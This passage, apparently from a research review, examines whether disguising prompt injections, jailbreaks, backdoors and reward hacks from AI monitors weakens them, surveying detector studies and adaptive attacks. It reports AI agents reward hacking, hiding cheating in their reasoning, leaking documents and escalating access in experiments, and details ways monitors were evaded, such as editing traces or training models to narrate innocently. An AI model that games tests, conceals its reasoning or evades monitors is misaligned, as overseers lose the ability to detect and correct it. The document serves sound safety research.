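Biswas attributes the fall in success to wording that looks innocent to the filter but also softens the instruction the target model reads. This is the argument that a gentler instruction is a weaker one, applied to a detector that never reads the model's reasoning. A fall in success therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack depended on its written steps. Biswas didn't test paraphrases chosen without regard to the filter's score, so some of the loss may come from rewording alone.

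The attacker also chose among the four versions without checking which worked. One category of injection told the model to put emoji in its answer, and all 13 originals succeeded. Ten of the versions chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2 still succeeded, but only four of those chosen to evade Prompt-Guard-2 did. An attacker who also tested the versions on the target model would have done at least as well. They could also have left alone any injection that the filter already missed, so Biswas treats the undetected-success rates of 15% to 17% as a lower bound.

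### Success with the defence turned on

RedVisor has a model analyse incoming documents in writing before it answers. Liu and colleagues tested it by giving the attacker full access to the model and the component that produces the analysis. The attacker searched for text to add to an injection that would make RedVisor likely to report no injection in its analysis.

The researchers measured localisation, the overlap between the passages the analysis identified and those the attacker planted, where 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how often the model followed the planted instruction despite the analysis. Each cell below gives the average for five standard attacks, then the result for the adapted attack.

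| Model | Localisation | Success with RedVisor on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 → 0.82 | 3% → 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 → 0.80 | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 → 0.85 | 3% → 4% |

The adapted attack made the analysis less accurate but barely raised the success rate. Liu and colleagues infer that the text needed to evade detection disrupts the payload, often leaving it too garbled to work.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The attacker searched only for text that would change the verdict and gave no weight to keeping the attack effective, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 in the combined loss used in the jailbreak tests. The search therefore couldn't show whether other text would have done both.

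The adaptive results also don't include the success rate of the altered prompts with RedVisor turned off. Without a defence, the five standard attacks on Llama-3-8B worked 58% to 73% of the time. If the altered prompts would have worked about as often, hiding didn't weaken the attack, and RedVisor was still protecting the model. If they would have worked only 5% of the time, the changes made to hide them ruined the attack. Running the same prompts without the defence would show whether hiding weakened them.

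The low success rate could mean that the analysis was still good enough. In a preliminary experiment, none of the five standard attacks worked on any of the three models when the researchers supplied a correct analysis. When Llama-3-8B wrote the analysis without the trained component, localisation was between 0.14 and 0.33, and the attacks worked 42% to 66% of the time. Localisation under the adapted attack was 0.82, so the analysis was much closer to a correct one.

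A rough calculation is consistent with both explanations. Suppose the fall from 0.94 to 0.82 occurred because the analysis completely missed about 12% of the injections. If these worked about two thirds of the time, as undefended attacks do, the success rate should have risen by about 8 percentage points instead of 2. Either the added text interfered with some of the payloads, or many of the less accurate analyses still identified enough of the injection to warn the model.

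Even the 2-point rise is uncertain. The 3% for Llama-3-8B is supposed to be an average over the five standard attacks, but their separate figures average about 1%. In any case, adapting gained the attacker little, since the strongest standard attack succeeded 4%, 7% and 5% of the time on the three models, almost the same rates as the adapted one.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also reports success rates with a defence turned on. Its detector finds the passages of incoming text that a model attended to most when processing the agent's action. A second model then receives those passages, the user's task, the action and a list of rules, and reasons in writing about whether the text contains an injection. The detector never reads the agent's reasoning. If an agent changed a password without mentioning it in its trace, as in the banking run described earlier, the second model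 would still receive the password change.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of two standard attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%. On WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks, it cut success from 31% to 2%. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed only slightly, from 73% to 71%. The attacker in these tests had not adapted to AgentWatcher, so the results don't show whether hiding from it would weaken the attack.

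Hiding from AgentWatcher may also weaken an attack, because a planted instruction has to influence the agent's action to succeed, and AgentWatcher selects the passages with the most influence. If it measured influence perfectly, an attacker could not keep an instruction out of those passages without making it ineffective. But it uses attention, which only approximates influence, so an effective instruction might still escape selection. An attacker could also let the detector select the instruction and try to make it look legitimate to the second model. This reasoning doesn't establish whether that would weaken the attack.

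### Rewriting finished traces

The attacker in the RedVisor test aimed only to change the verdict. In TraceGuard's main adaptive test, Guo and colleagues counted an evasion only if it preserved the attack. They tested two small models as detectors, each with and without TraceGuard's training. Against each of the four detectors, they used a larger model to try to disguise 180 traces in five separate runs each, for 3,600 runs in all. The larger model had 20 queries per run, and its only feedback was whether the detector classified the latest version as benign.

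| Detector | Runs with no valid evasion, untrained | Runs with no valid evasion, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.0% | 62.1% |

Training made the detectors much harder to evade, but the attacker still found a disguise that preserved the attack in 27% of runs against one trained detector and 38% against the other. In a separate test, the same detectors wrongly flagged about 7% and 14% of harmless traces. The Llama detector therefore missed many disguised attacks despite raising many false alarms.

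Guo and colleagues explain the difficulty much as Park and colleagues explained the STAR results. If the attacker only rewords the trace superficially, one step may still contradict the others, but removing the corrupted step may remove the attack. The attacker also doesn't learn which step led to detection. In the pencil sum, the attacker could describe the added seven more smoothly, but nothing in the question would support the new line.

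This account is plausible, but the results don't test it, because the survival rates combine two kinds of failure. A run counts as a failure for the attacker if the rewrites kept the corrupted reasoning and were caught, or if they passed as benign because they had lost it. Only the second kind would show that hiding weakens the attack. The researchers could separate the two by recording which requirement each rejected rewrite failed.

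The choice of traces may also have made the detectors look more robust than they are. The researchers used only traces for which both the trained and untrained versions of a model had judged every step correctly. In the main tests, untrained Llama3.2-3B scored below 3% on average at locating the first unsupported step, so the traces it judged perfectly were probably unusually easy to judge, and more typical traces might be easier to disguise.

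A second attacker had access to the detector's gradients, which show how small changes to the text would affect its verdict. This attacker evaded the trained detectors in only 1.1% or 2.2% of attempts, depending on how much text it could add. Despite having more information, it evidently wasn't the stronger attacker, probably because it could only add text at the end of the trace, while the attacker with less information could reword the unsupported step. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that TraceGuard would withstand a well-informed attacker that could also reword that step.

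Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran a similar test on records of simulated agents. Some records contain prompt injections, and others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful request into steps that each look harmless. The monitors read the agent's actions and its visible messages, which usually include some reasoning.

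For each kind of attack, the researchers took 40 records that a monitor had flagged. A language model got up to five attempts to disguise each one, and after every failure it received feedback on where and why the monitor had flagged the record. It could rewrite the agent's remarks and, in the injection records, the planted instruction, but not the agent's actions. An evasion counted only if the harmful action remained and, for injections, the rewritten instruction still specified the same action on the same target.

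| What the monitor judges | Alarm threshold (scale of 1 to 10) | Injections disguised | Decomposition attacks disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall intent of the conversation | 5 | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| The agent's current action | 5 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The agent's current action | Set for at most 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Without the check on the planted instruction, the first monitor would have appeared to miss eight disguised injections instead of five. Still, most failed disguises left the attack intact but didn't hide it. The harm survived in 87% to 91% of attempts to disguise injections and 97% to 100% of attempts to disguise decomposition attacks.

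The design of the test largely guaranteed this result, so it is weak evidence that hiding leaves the attack intact. The test used frozen records that already contained the harmful action, and the attacker couldn't change that action. Nobody gave the rewritten instruction to an agent to see whether it would still obey. A live agent might have refused the gentler instruction, and the results would not show this.

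Frozen records also limit what the attacker can hide, because the attacker can't edit the actions that an action monitor judges. A live attacker might get the agent to reach the same goal through less conspicuous actions. Pramod and colleagues describe the test as evidence about a constrained attack, not an estimate of how often a live attacker would succeed.

The pilot tests give weak evidence that disguising an attack can break it. When the attacker could rewrite the whole record freely, the result was no longer harmful 30% to 60% of the time. But this happened more often with a different rewriting model than with the first, so some of these failures came from poor rewriting rather than a conflict between stealth and success.

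The first monitor was also hard to evade because it flagged so many harmless cases that it would be useless in practice. On the injection records, it flagged at least 63% of them at every threshold. In those cases, the agent had read the planted instruction and refused it, so the monitor was evidently reacting to the instruction rather than to what the agent did. Its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's action had an AUROC of 0.985, so its results deserve more weight.

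A threshold of only 1.2 kept the second monitor within the limit of 10% false positives on injections. Its score is the average of five ratings, so one 2 and four 1s were enough to raise the alarm. That threshold is hard to evade, but the defender can still use it because harmless records rarely raised the alarm. The sample is also small, so even five evasions out of 40 are compatible with a true evasion rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

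More attempts didn't help much in either study. The attackers in the monitoring study gained nothing after the second round, and the attacker found no further ways past the trained Llama detector after the eighth query. These limits could come from the detectors or from the rewriting models, which may have stopped producing new kinds of rewrites.

Unlike the STAR test, neither of these tests required the attacker to make a victim model write the disguised reasoning. According to the argument from necessary reasoning, much of the weakening of the attack should come from that step.

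ReasoningShield reads the user's question and the trace to look for harmful content. Li and colleagues report that it remains effective under adversarial attacks, but good detection doesn't show whether a disguised attack would still succeed. If the disguise removes the details that made a trace harmful, the trace is of little use to the attacker even when it passes as safe.

Human reviewers could measure this with the researchers' own labels. The researchers call a trace harmful if it contains details someone could act on, and potentially harmful if it only hints at a method. The reviewers would label each trace before and after the disguise. If many traces went from harmful to potentially harmful, hiding would have weakened the attack, even if the detector missed them all.

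### The tests side by side

In the table below, "working" means that the attack met the study's own test of success. The two studies of finished records did not rerun the victim model for this test.

| Study and detector | What the detector reads | What the attacker knew and aimed for | Was success checked after the disguise? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas: two input filters | Incoming text | Knew the filter's scores; aimed only to evade | Yes, on a live model | Mostly hidden but not working; 15% to 17% hidden and working |
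| Liu and colleagues: RedVisor | Incoming text, about which it writes its own analysis | Knew everything; aimed only to evade | Only with the defence on | 4% to 7% worked; unclear whether the rest were broken or blocked |
| Wang and colleagues: AgentWatcher | The user's task, influential passages and the agent's action | Standard attacks, not adapted to the detector | Not applicable | 0% to 2% worked on AgentDojo and WASP; no evidence on the cost of hiding |
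| Guo and colleagues: TraceGuard | The question, trace and answer | Knew only the verdict; aimed to evade and keep the attack | Yes, in the edited trace | 27% to 38% of runs hidden and working; the rest broken or visible |
| Pramod and colleagues: transcript monitors | The agent's messages and actions, with earlier context | Knew where and why the alarm was raised; aimed to evade and keep the attack | Yes, in the edited record | Mostly working but visible; 0 to 5 of 40 hidden and working |

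## When can an attack stay hidden at no cost?

An attacker may be able to hide by changing what the detector reads without weakening the attack. This can happen when the trace only comments on actions that do the harm by themselves, or when the attacker controls the model's training. An attacker who searches hard enough may also find an attack that is both hidden and effective.

### When the trace only narrates

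*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied reward hacks, in which an agent passes a test without doing the task. Suppose someone asks for a program that calculates how many pencils any class has left, but the test only checks one class, which has 32 left. An agent could pass by writing a program that always prints 32.

The researchers used 1,095 hacks and 984 honest solutions from a public collection of command-line tasks. Each record contains the agent's stated reasoning, its commands and their output. A language model acted as the monitor and gave each record a suspicion score. The researchers aimed for an alarm threshold that 5% of honest solutions would reach, but 8.4% reached it.

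About 77% of the hacks were evident from the actions alone. A monitor that read the whole record caught the other 23%, the reasoning-dependent subset, but a second monitor that saw only the commands and outputs missed them.

Shiromani and Richter then changed only the stated reasoning and left every command and output as it was. Of 209 hacks from the subset, the second monitor caught 96% before the change and 4% after it. When instructed to look for work that was only superficially complete, the monitor caught 94% before the change and 11% after it.

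All these hacks had already passed their tests, so the attack success rate stayed at 100% and evading detection did not weaken the attack. The undetected-success rate within the subset therefore rose from about 4% to 96%. Rewording alone doesn't explain the change, because when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without altering its meaning, the catch rate on 33 of these hacks fell only from 91% to 85%.

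### How the pooled figure hides the failure

Shiromani and Richter also measured the effect on a random sample of 150 hacks that the first monitor had caught. Their percentages imply the following counts for the second monitor.

| Kind of hack | Number | Caught before the change | Caught after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident from actions | 117 | 117 (100%) | 108 (92%) |
| Reasoning-dependent | 33 | 30 (91%) | 2 (6%) |
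| All | 150 | 147 (98%) | 110 (73%) |

The pooled catch rate weights each group by its size, so after the change it is 0.78 × 92% + 0.22 × 6%, or about 73%. Missing every reasoning-dependent hack would have lowered the pooled rate by only 20 percentage points.

The 73% is misleading on its own, because nearly all the hacks this monitor still caught could have been caught without reading any reasoning. This monitor caught two of the 33 hacks for which the reasoning supplied the decisive evidence.

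The subset ranged from 10% to 44% of all hacks, depending on which monitor judged the actions and how strict its threshold was. The catch rate within it fell by 82 to 94 points in every version that Shiromani and Richter tried. They also split the 150 hacks using the collection's own labels, which don't depend on these monitors. The catch rate fell from 99% to 64% for hacks that left work undone, but only from 97% to 87% for hacks that tampered with the test or its inputs.

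### Would a live agent write such a trace?

The main objection to this study is that another model edited the traces after the agents wrote them, as in the TraceGuard test, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could make a live model write the same text. The editing model also knew how each episode ended, but that matters less, because an editor that saw only what the agent had seen at each step still cut the catch rate from 92% to 12% on 50 hacks.

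Shiromani and Richter also tested live agents. They told Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to cheat on 27 tasks while describing their work as honest. The agents produced 127 hacks that passed the tests. The monitor caught all of them, and still caught 124 after the researchers edited the reasoning as before.

The alarm threshold made hacks easier to catch, but it also flagged 8% of honest solutions from two of the agents and 26% of those from GPT-5.4. At a stricter threshold, which flagged at most 2% of honest solutions, four of the 127 hacks went undetected even without editing.

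The live test also included few of the kind of hacks that had been hard to detect. In 111 of the 127 hacks, the actions clearly revealed the cheating. Of the other 16, the monitor caught 13 after the edit. At the threshold from the main experiment, it caught eight of the 16 before the edit and five after it. These results suggest that the agents' commands usually revealed their cheating, but 16 cases are too few to show what happens when the commands look innocent.

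A prompt alone might not be able to do what the editing did. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) investigates why models have so little control over their reasoning text, using instructions such as leaving out a certain word or numbering every sentence. But Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* that live agents given suitably chosen instructions evaded monitors more often and completed a hidden task at least as often, with both outcomes measured on the same runs. The researchers put those instructions in the system prompt, which an outsider rarely controls. They also developed a better monitor, which caught 74% of such runs at a 5% false positive rate.

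### What restored detection?

Shiromani and Richter tried several ways to help the monitor detect the edited hacks. Each row below has its own threshold, again chosen to target a 5% false positive rate.

| Help for the monitor | Edited hacks caught | Hacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 150 |
| Told to look for superficial work | 10% | 150 |
| Told to check the reasoning against the commands and outputs | 5% | 150 |
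| Told which step contained the hack | 4% | 150 |
| Told to ignore the stated reasoning | 4% | 251 |
| Warned about edited reasoning and shown two examples | 20% | 100 |
| Shown a genuine solution to the same task | 48% | 150 |

The monitor evidently couldn't ignore the reasoning as instructed. Its average suspicion score fell from 0.84 to 0.14 after the edit, although the commands it was supposed to judge were identical. Removing the reasoning from its input would solve that problem, but a monitor that sees only the actions misses these hacks by definition. Combining the actions-only monitor's score with that of the monitor that reads everything caught at most 1% of the edited hacks.

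A genuine solution helped the monitor most because it came from outside the trace, but the monitor still missed about half the hacks. Shiromani and Richter suggest that a reliable check would have to test the work independently instead of relying on a model to compare two records. In the pencil example, running the program on a second class would expose the cheat, whatever reasoning the agent gave.

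Using a monitor's internal activations also helped detect edited hacks. The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial monitor's activations, so they used two open models as stand-ins. When asked for a verdict, these models barely distinguished edited hacks from honest solutions, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.69. Simple classifiers trained on their activations reached 0.94 and 0.98. Those classifiers had seen other edited hacks in training, while classifiers trained only on unedited hacks reached 0.86. That would still be a large improvement, but nobody tested the classifiers against an attacker trying to fool them.

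Some models also produce separate hidden reasoning before the remarks that accompany their commands, and the edits changed only the remarks. Hidden reasoning was available for 13 of the 16 less obvious live hacks. At the threshold from the main experiment, the monitor caught 11 of these 13 from the hidden reasoning and five from the edited remarks. A provider that can read the hidden reasoning may therefore be able to detect such hacks more reliably than its customers can, at least until an attacker finds a way to influence that text too.

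### When the attacker controls training

An attacker who trains the model doesn't have to edit its traces afterwards. Shiromani and Richter trained a small model on edited reasoning, then had it write the reasoning for 29 records whose commands were held fixed. The monitor caught four of the records, compared with 11 when the untrained model wrote the reasoning. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), partly because the untrained model already tended to describe commands neutrally.

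Attacks trained into a model can also leave its reasoning looking benign while it gives the attacker's answer, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues. They themselves studied backdoored models that reason about images. These models start reasoning correctly, then switch to the attacker's answer when the image contains a trigger. The switch can look like honest self-correction, so its wording doesn't reliably reveal the attack.

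Their detector, InertiaGuard, compares how far the model's answer moves with how uncertain the model was about what to write. At the end of each sentence, the detector asks the model for its answer so far and records the probability of each option. For any stretch of reasoning, let *B* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later and earlier answer probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. Let *H* be the sum of the next-token entropies over the stretch. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more tokens become plausible. The belief inertia is

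*BI* = *H* − *B*.

Suppose a question has four options, and the model moves from 97% on A to 97% on C, with 1% on each of the others. *B* is then about 4.4. If the model wrote 20 tokens in between with an average entropy of 0.05, *H* is 1 and *BI* is −3.4. If the average entropy was 0.5, meaning the model was less certain what to write, *H* is 10 and *BI* is 5.6. The first case is more suspicious because the model changed its answer while writing text it was almost sure to write.

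To see why, suppose a single sentence raises the probability of C from 1% to 99%. If the 1% figure correctly averages over everything the model might write next, the model had at most about a 1% chance of writing that sentence, because otherwise C would already have been more likely. So an honest model's answer probabilities should shift this much only after text it was unlikely to write. In a backdoored model, the trigger makes the shift almost certain, but the answer probabilities just before the shift may still favour the honest answer.

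Zhang and colleagues prove that *BI* can't be negative if the answer probabilities are consistent in this way and the model always picks the most probable token. Real models don't fully meet these conditions, so they set the alarm threshold using 50 clean traces. InertiaGuard uses the lowest *BI* among stretches containing a token whose probabilities change substantially when a black frame replaces the image. Ignoring other stretches avoids false alarms from routine text such as arithmetic, which can also have low *BI*.

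Across four attacks, the statistic's AUROC averaged 0.993 on the two question sets that the attackers had used in training and 0.979 on two others. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall averaged 97% on the first two sets and 90% on the others. A large model that read the trace and saw the image caught 91% of successful attacks on the first two sets but only 35% on the others.

These results cover only attacks with a visible switch in the trace, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it had one. They don't show whether InertiaGuard would catch a model whose reasoning looked honest throughout.

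The tests against adapted attacks show that an attacker who controls training can make an attack much harder to detect while weakening it only slightly. On one question set, an ordinary attack called ReWire succeeded 89.5% of the time and InertiaGuard caught 98.1% of the successes, so 1.7% of attempts succeeded undetected. A version that changed the answer more gradually succeeded 80.0% of the time, but InertiaGuard caught only 78.4% of those successes, so about 17% of attempts succeeded undetected. The attacker gave up 9.5 percentage points of overall success and got ten times as many undetected successes. By the break-even formula, the adapted attack needed to keep only 9% of the original success rate, and it kept 89%.

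Another adapted attack, which interfered with the detector's first reading of the model's answer, succeeded 93.5% of the time, almost as often as the best of the four ordinary attacks on the same questions (95.0%). InertiaGuard still caught 87.0% of the successes, so about 12% of all attempts succeeded undetected.

The defender in these tests also had advantages, including access to the model's probabilities and questions with a fixed list of answers. InertiaGuard's recall at strict thresholds fell when the researchers removed the answer options.

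### When the attacker searches harder

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test was weak. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training models to resist jailbreaks. Both use pairs of prompts that contain the same harmful request, stated plainly in one and disguised in the other. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to write the same response to both prompts. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches it to have matching activations on both just before it starts to respond.

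The researchers tested each defence with fixed prompts, then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The table gives attack success rates for Phi-4-reasoning.

| Attacker | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Trained attacker | 97% | 15.3% | 0% |

The two defences perform almost identically against fixed prompts, but ACT is clearly better against a trained attacker. Someone who tested them only on fixed prompts would have had no reason to choose ACT.

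Part of the change comes from the trained attacker having up to 40 attempts at each harmful request and needing only one success. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 0.4% per attempt would produce the 15.3%. A test with about 100 fixed prompts could easily miss a weakness that small.

The trained attacker also succeeded more often on requests it had practised: 67% of the 15 it had trained on, but only 6% of the 85 new ones. The average of 15.3% therefore understates the risk from an attacker who has one specific goal and can practise achieving it.

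Repeated attempts explain only part of a trained attacker's success. On a prompt-injection test with Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against BCT and 0.7% against ACT. A trained attacker with eight attempts succeeded in 94% of cases against BCT and 59% against ACT. Eight independent tries at the fixed rates would succeed in only about 18% and 5% of cases. ACT had stopped every jailbreak on this model, but it failed against the trained attacker in most injection cases.

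Shah and colleagues measured whether models resisted attacks, not whether a detector caught them, so their figures don't directly show whether hiding an attack weakens it. But a detector's performance can depend just as much on the choice of attacker. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether a robot model's actions match its written plan. Its AUROC was 0.996 against a simple text attack and 0.493 against an adapted one, which is no better than guessing. Those figures measure only how well the detector caught the attacks, not whether the attacks still worked.

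In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) achieved success rates above 90% against three published injection filters and 71% against a fourth by adapting their attack to each filter's score. Two of the filters came from the same developers as those in Biswas's test, where disguised injections succeeded undetected only 15% to 17% of the time. The target models and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Nasr and colleagues ran a much longer search than Biswas, whose attacker had only four rewrites to choose from. Much of the weakening that Biswas measured may therefore come from how few rewrites that attacker tried.

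### "No cost was found" and "no cost exists"

One example can show that hiding doesn't weaken an attack, at least for a particular model, detector and task, if the hidden attack succeeds as often as the best visible one. The StrategyQA result for Qwen3 32B comes close, since the adapted attack succeeded slightly more often than the original and mostly escaped STAR.

Experiments in which hiding weakens the attack can't prove that it always does, because a better attack may exist. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about defences in general, noting that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The evidence is stronger when many people have searched hard for a better attack than when only one adaptation has been tried, but it still isn't proof. A proof would have to show that every successful attack leaves something the detector can see, which doesn't follow merely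 from the attack requiring the model to reason.

An experiment may also find no loss in attack strength because its design rules one out, as with the frozen records in Pramod and colleagues' test. Shiromani and Richter also kept every command fixed, so their study doesn't measure how much weaker a live model's attack would be if the model had to write innocent-looking reasoning while choosing its own commands.

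The comparison can also mislead if the attacker searches harder for the hidden attack than for the visible one, so a fair test has to put the same effort into both. Suppose an untuned visible attack succeeds 40% of the time and a carefully tuned hidden attack succeeds 60% of the time. If the same tuning would have raised the visible attack to 95%, hiding lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points, even though it appeared to raise it by 20.

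An experiment with a small sample can also miss a real drop in an attack's success rate. If both attacks succeed about half the time, an experimenter needs roughly 770 attempts with each to estimate the difference to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. With 50 attempts each, the margin is about 20 points, so an experiment that finds "no significant difference" could still have missed a substantial loss.

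## How long can monitoring count on this cost?

Each measured evasion cost applies to one model, and developers release new models every few months. An outsider who controls only the prompt can't change the model, but a new release can change the cost. The cost falls if the new model can reach the attacker's result with fewer written steps, or if it readily writes whatever trace the prompt asks for. For example, a model that could do the whole pencil sum in a single pass could answer 39 without writing down the added seven. The cost rises if the new model depends more on what it writes.

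A model that learns in training to hide its own misconduct is a different problem, but the same training might also help attackers if it makes the model less open about everything it does wrong.

### When training penalises the trace

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and "not part of any production model", so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

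During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The traces from this run would have made the penalty look effective even though hacking increased. Suppose the model produced 1,000 hacks at the start and, after the same 26% growth, 1,260 at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of the first 1,000 and about 801 of the final 1,260. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would have caught about 10% fewer at the end, while the number it missed rose from 112 to about 459.

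In a comparable run, Google hid the trace from the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from only two runs. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, and it isn't clear whether longer training would have eliminated the remaining mentions.

Nobody attacked this model from outside. It might also have become less likely to mention a planted instruction, which would make an outsider's attack somewhat harder to detect without weakening it. Or it might only have learned to avoid certain words about cheating. Running the same prompt injections on the model before and after the penalty would show which of these happened.

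In an October 2025 study, by contrast, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 against both a reasoning monitor and an output monitor, and the model could not use reasoning to succeed more often at a hidden task without alerting the monitors. The two results are compatible if Google's shortcuts needed less reasoning than that hidden task, since a model that can cheat on a test without working anything out has little it must write down.

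### Can a model write the trace it is asked for?

An outsider who wants an innocent-looking trace has to get the victim model to write it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control, a test of how well models can control their traces when asked. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence. The tasks are built from exam questions, programming problems and tests of tool use. A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

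The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and scores also varied with the conditions. The models had usually understood the instruction, because their traces often included a remark that they were breaking it, and they then kept breaking it.

| Change | Effect on control over the trace |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Somewhat higher, levelling off at the largest sizes |
| Longer reasoning | Lower |
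| More reinforcement learning | Lower; for one 7-billion-parameter model, by a factor of more than ten |
| Telling the model that someone is monitoring it | Slightly higher |
| Automated search for better prompts | Higher on the instructions used in the search, with little benefit on new kinds |

OpenAI doesn't know why control is so low. Part of the reason it falls with longer reasoning could be that a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip. A model that keeps to a rule in 99% of sentences, independently each time, gets through a 20-sentence trace without a slip 82% of the time, but through a 300-sentence trace only 5% of the time. This also helps a monitor, since one slip may be enough to reveal an attack.

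These scores are encouraging for defenders if an attacker has to dictate what the trace looks like. In CoT-Control the user openly asks for a harmless change, and models would probably comply no more often if the request came from planted text. But an attacker doesn't need a trace in lower-case letters and may only need the model to leave out one subject. Mittal found that models followed rules about avoiding a word fairly easily, though in their answers and not in their traces. An attacker who can retry also doesn't need reliable control, because at a rate of 15.4% the model would comply on about one attempt in six or seven.

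Low control also does nothing against an attack that needs no disguise, such as getting an agent to forward an email.

Other models can score higher than the highest score in OpenAI's test. In a forum post, Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other models, including newer ones, and that Google's models generally have more control than OpenAI's. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before CoT-Control existed, so users had no score to check at the time. The post is weaker evidence than a full study, but it gives a reason not to assume that an untested model resembles the 13 tested ones.

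The score is also an unreliable substitute for testing the monitor itself. In a comparison of 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction used and the method of evaluating monitoring. OpenAI now plans to publish measures of both control and monitorability for its new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

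### Do models notice that someone is reading?

Telling a model about the monitor slightly increased its control in OpenAI's test. In *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026) studied whether agents work out for themselves that a monitor is reading their reasoning. They gave five models routine office work, with instructions that also set a harmful hidden task. The models were told to raise a user's access rights while sorting support documents, or to leak confidential documents while emailing bills to clients.

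When the monitor intervened, the agent received one of five cues: a message saying that the system had blocked it for suspicious activity, the same message with only a 50% chance of appearing, a bare timeout, a delay of about five minutes, or an unexplained event such as the system reversing one of its changes. Each model did 20 runs for every combination of cue and task. Each run had 10 episodes, and the agent remembered the earlier ones.

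Another model then rated, on a five-level scale, how aware the agent seemed of being monitored. Jalilifard and colleagues counted an agent as having noticed only at the top two levels, where it explicitly suggested that someone was monitoring its reasoning or was confident of it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has its own columns because it noticed far more often than the other four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

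| Cue | Leaking documents: Sonnet 4.5 | Leaking documents: highest of the others | Raising access: Sonnet 4.5 | Raising access: highest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking message every time | 14.0% | 1.5% | 18.5% | 2.5% |
| Blocking message half the time | 7.5% | 0% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Timeout | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delay | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Unexplained event | 2.0% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

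Averaged over all the combinations, models noticed the monitoring in about 2% of episodes, and Sonnet 4.5 accounted for roughly four fifths of that. When the cues were timeouts and delays, models noticed in only two of the 20 combinations of model, task and timing cue, and never in more than 3.3% of episodes. Weak cues are therefore only sometimes enough for a model to detect monitoring, although Jalilifard and colleagues conclude that they are sufficient.

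More capable models didn't clearly notice more often. Opus 4.5 is generally stronger than Sonnet 4.5, yet it noticed much less often. All three Claude models are a generation old, so newer ones might behave differently.

The ratings depend on what the agent wrote. A model could suspect a monitor and not mention it, as Jalilifard and colleagues point out, so the true rate of suspicion may be higher.

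Whether the model notices the monitor probably matters less in an outsider's one-off attack, since the attacker can tell the model about it. It matters more for an agent that works for a long time and remembers what happened when the system blocked it. Hiding the reason for a block doesn't reliably keep the model from noticing. Models rarely noticed the monitor after timeouts and delays, but unexplained events produced the highest rate of noticing in the table.

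### Training a model to reveal more

Developers can also try to make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues do so with a reward based on mutual information, which here measures how much better the prompt and trace together predict the output than the prompt alone does.

The method samples several traces and outputs for the same prompt. It then computes how probable each output is after its own trace, and compares this with the average over all the sampled traces. The reward is

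[log *P*(output given its own trace) − log (average of *P*(output given each trace))] / number of tokens in the output.

Suppose a model writes four traces for the pencil sum, and only one contains the added seven. The answer 39 has a probability of 0.90 after that trace and 0.02 after each of the other three. The average is 0.24, so if 39 is a single token, the reward is log(0.90/0.24), or about 1.3. If 39 were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace wouldn't help predict the answer.

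Anwar and colleagues add a cap on the reward, so that the most informative quarter of traces all receive the same amount and training concentrates on the others. They also limit how much the model's output after a given trace can differ from what the original model would have produced. Without this limit, the model could get the reward by using a private code, such as starting the trace with a certain harmless word whenever it was going to add seven.

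The reward never uses a monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn which monitor it would have to fool. Anwar and colleagues tested this reward on the model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The table gives the monitor's results before and after the new training.

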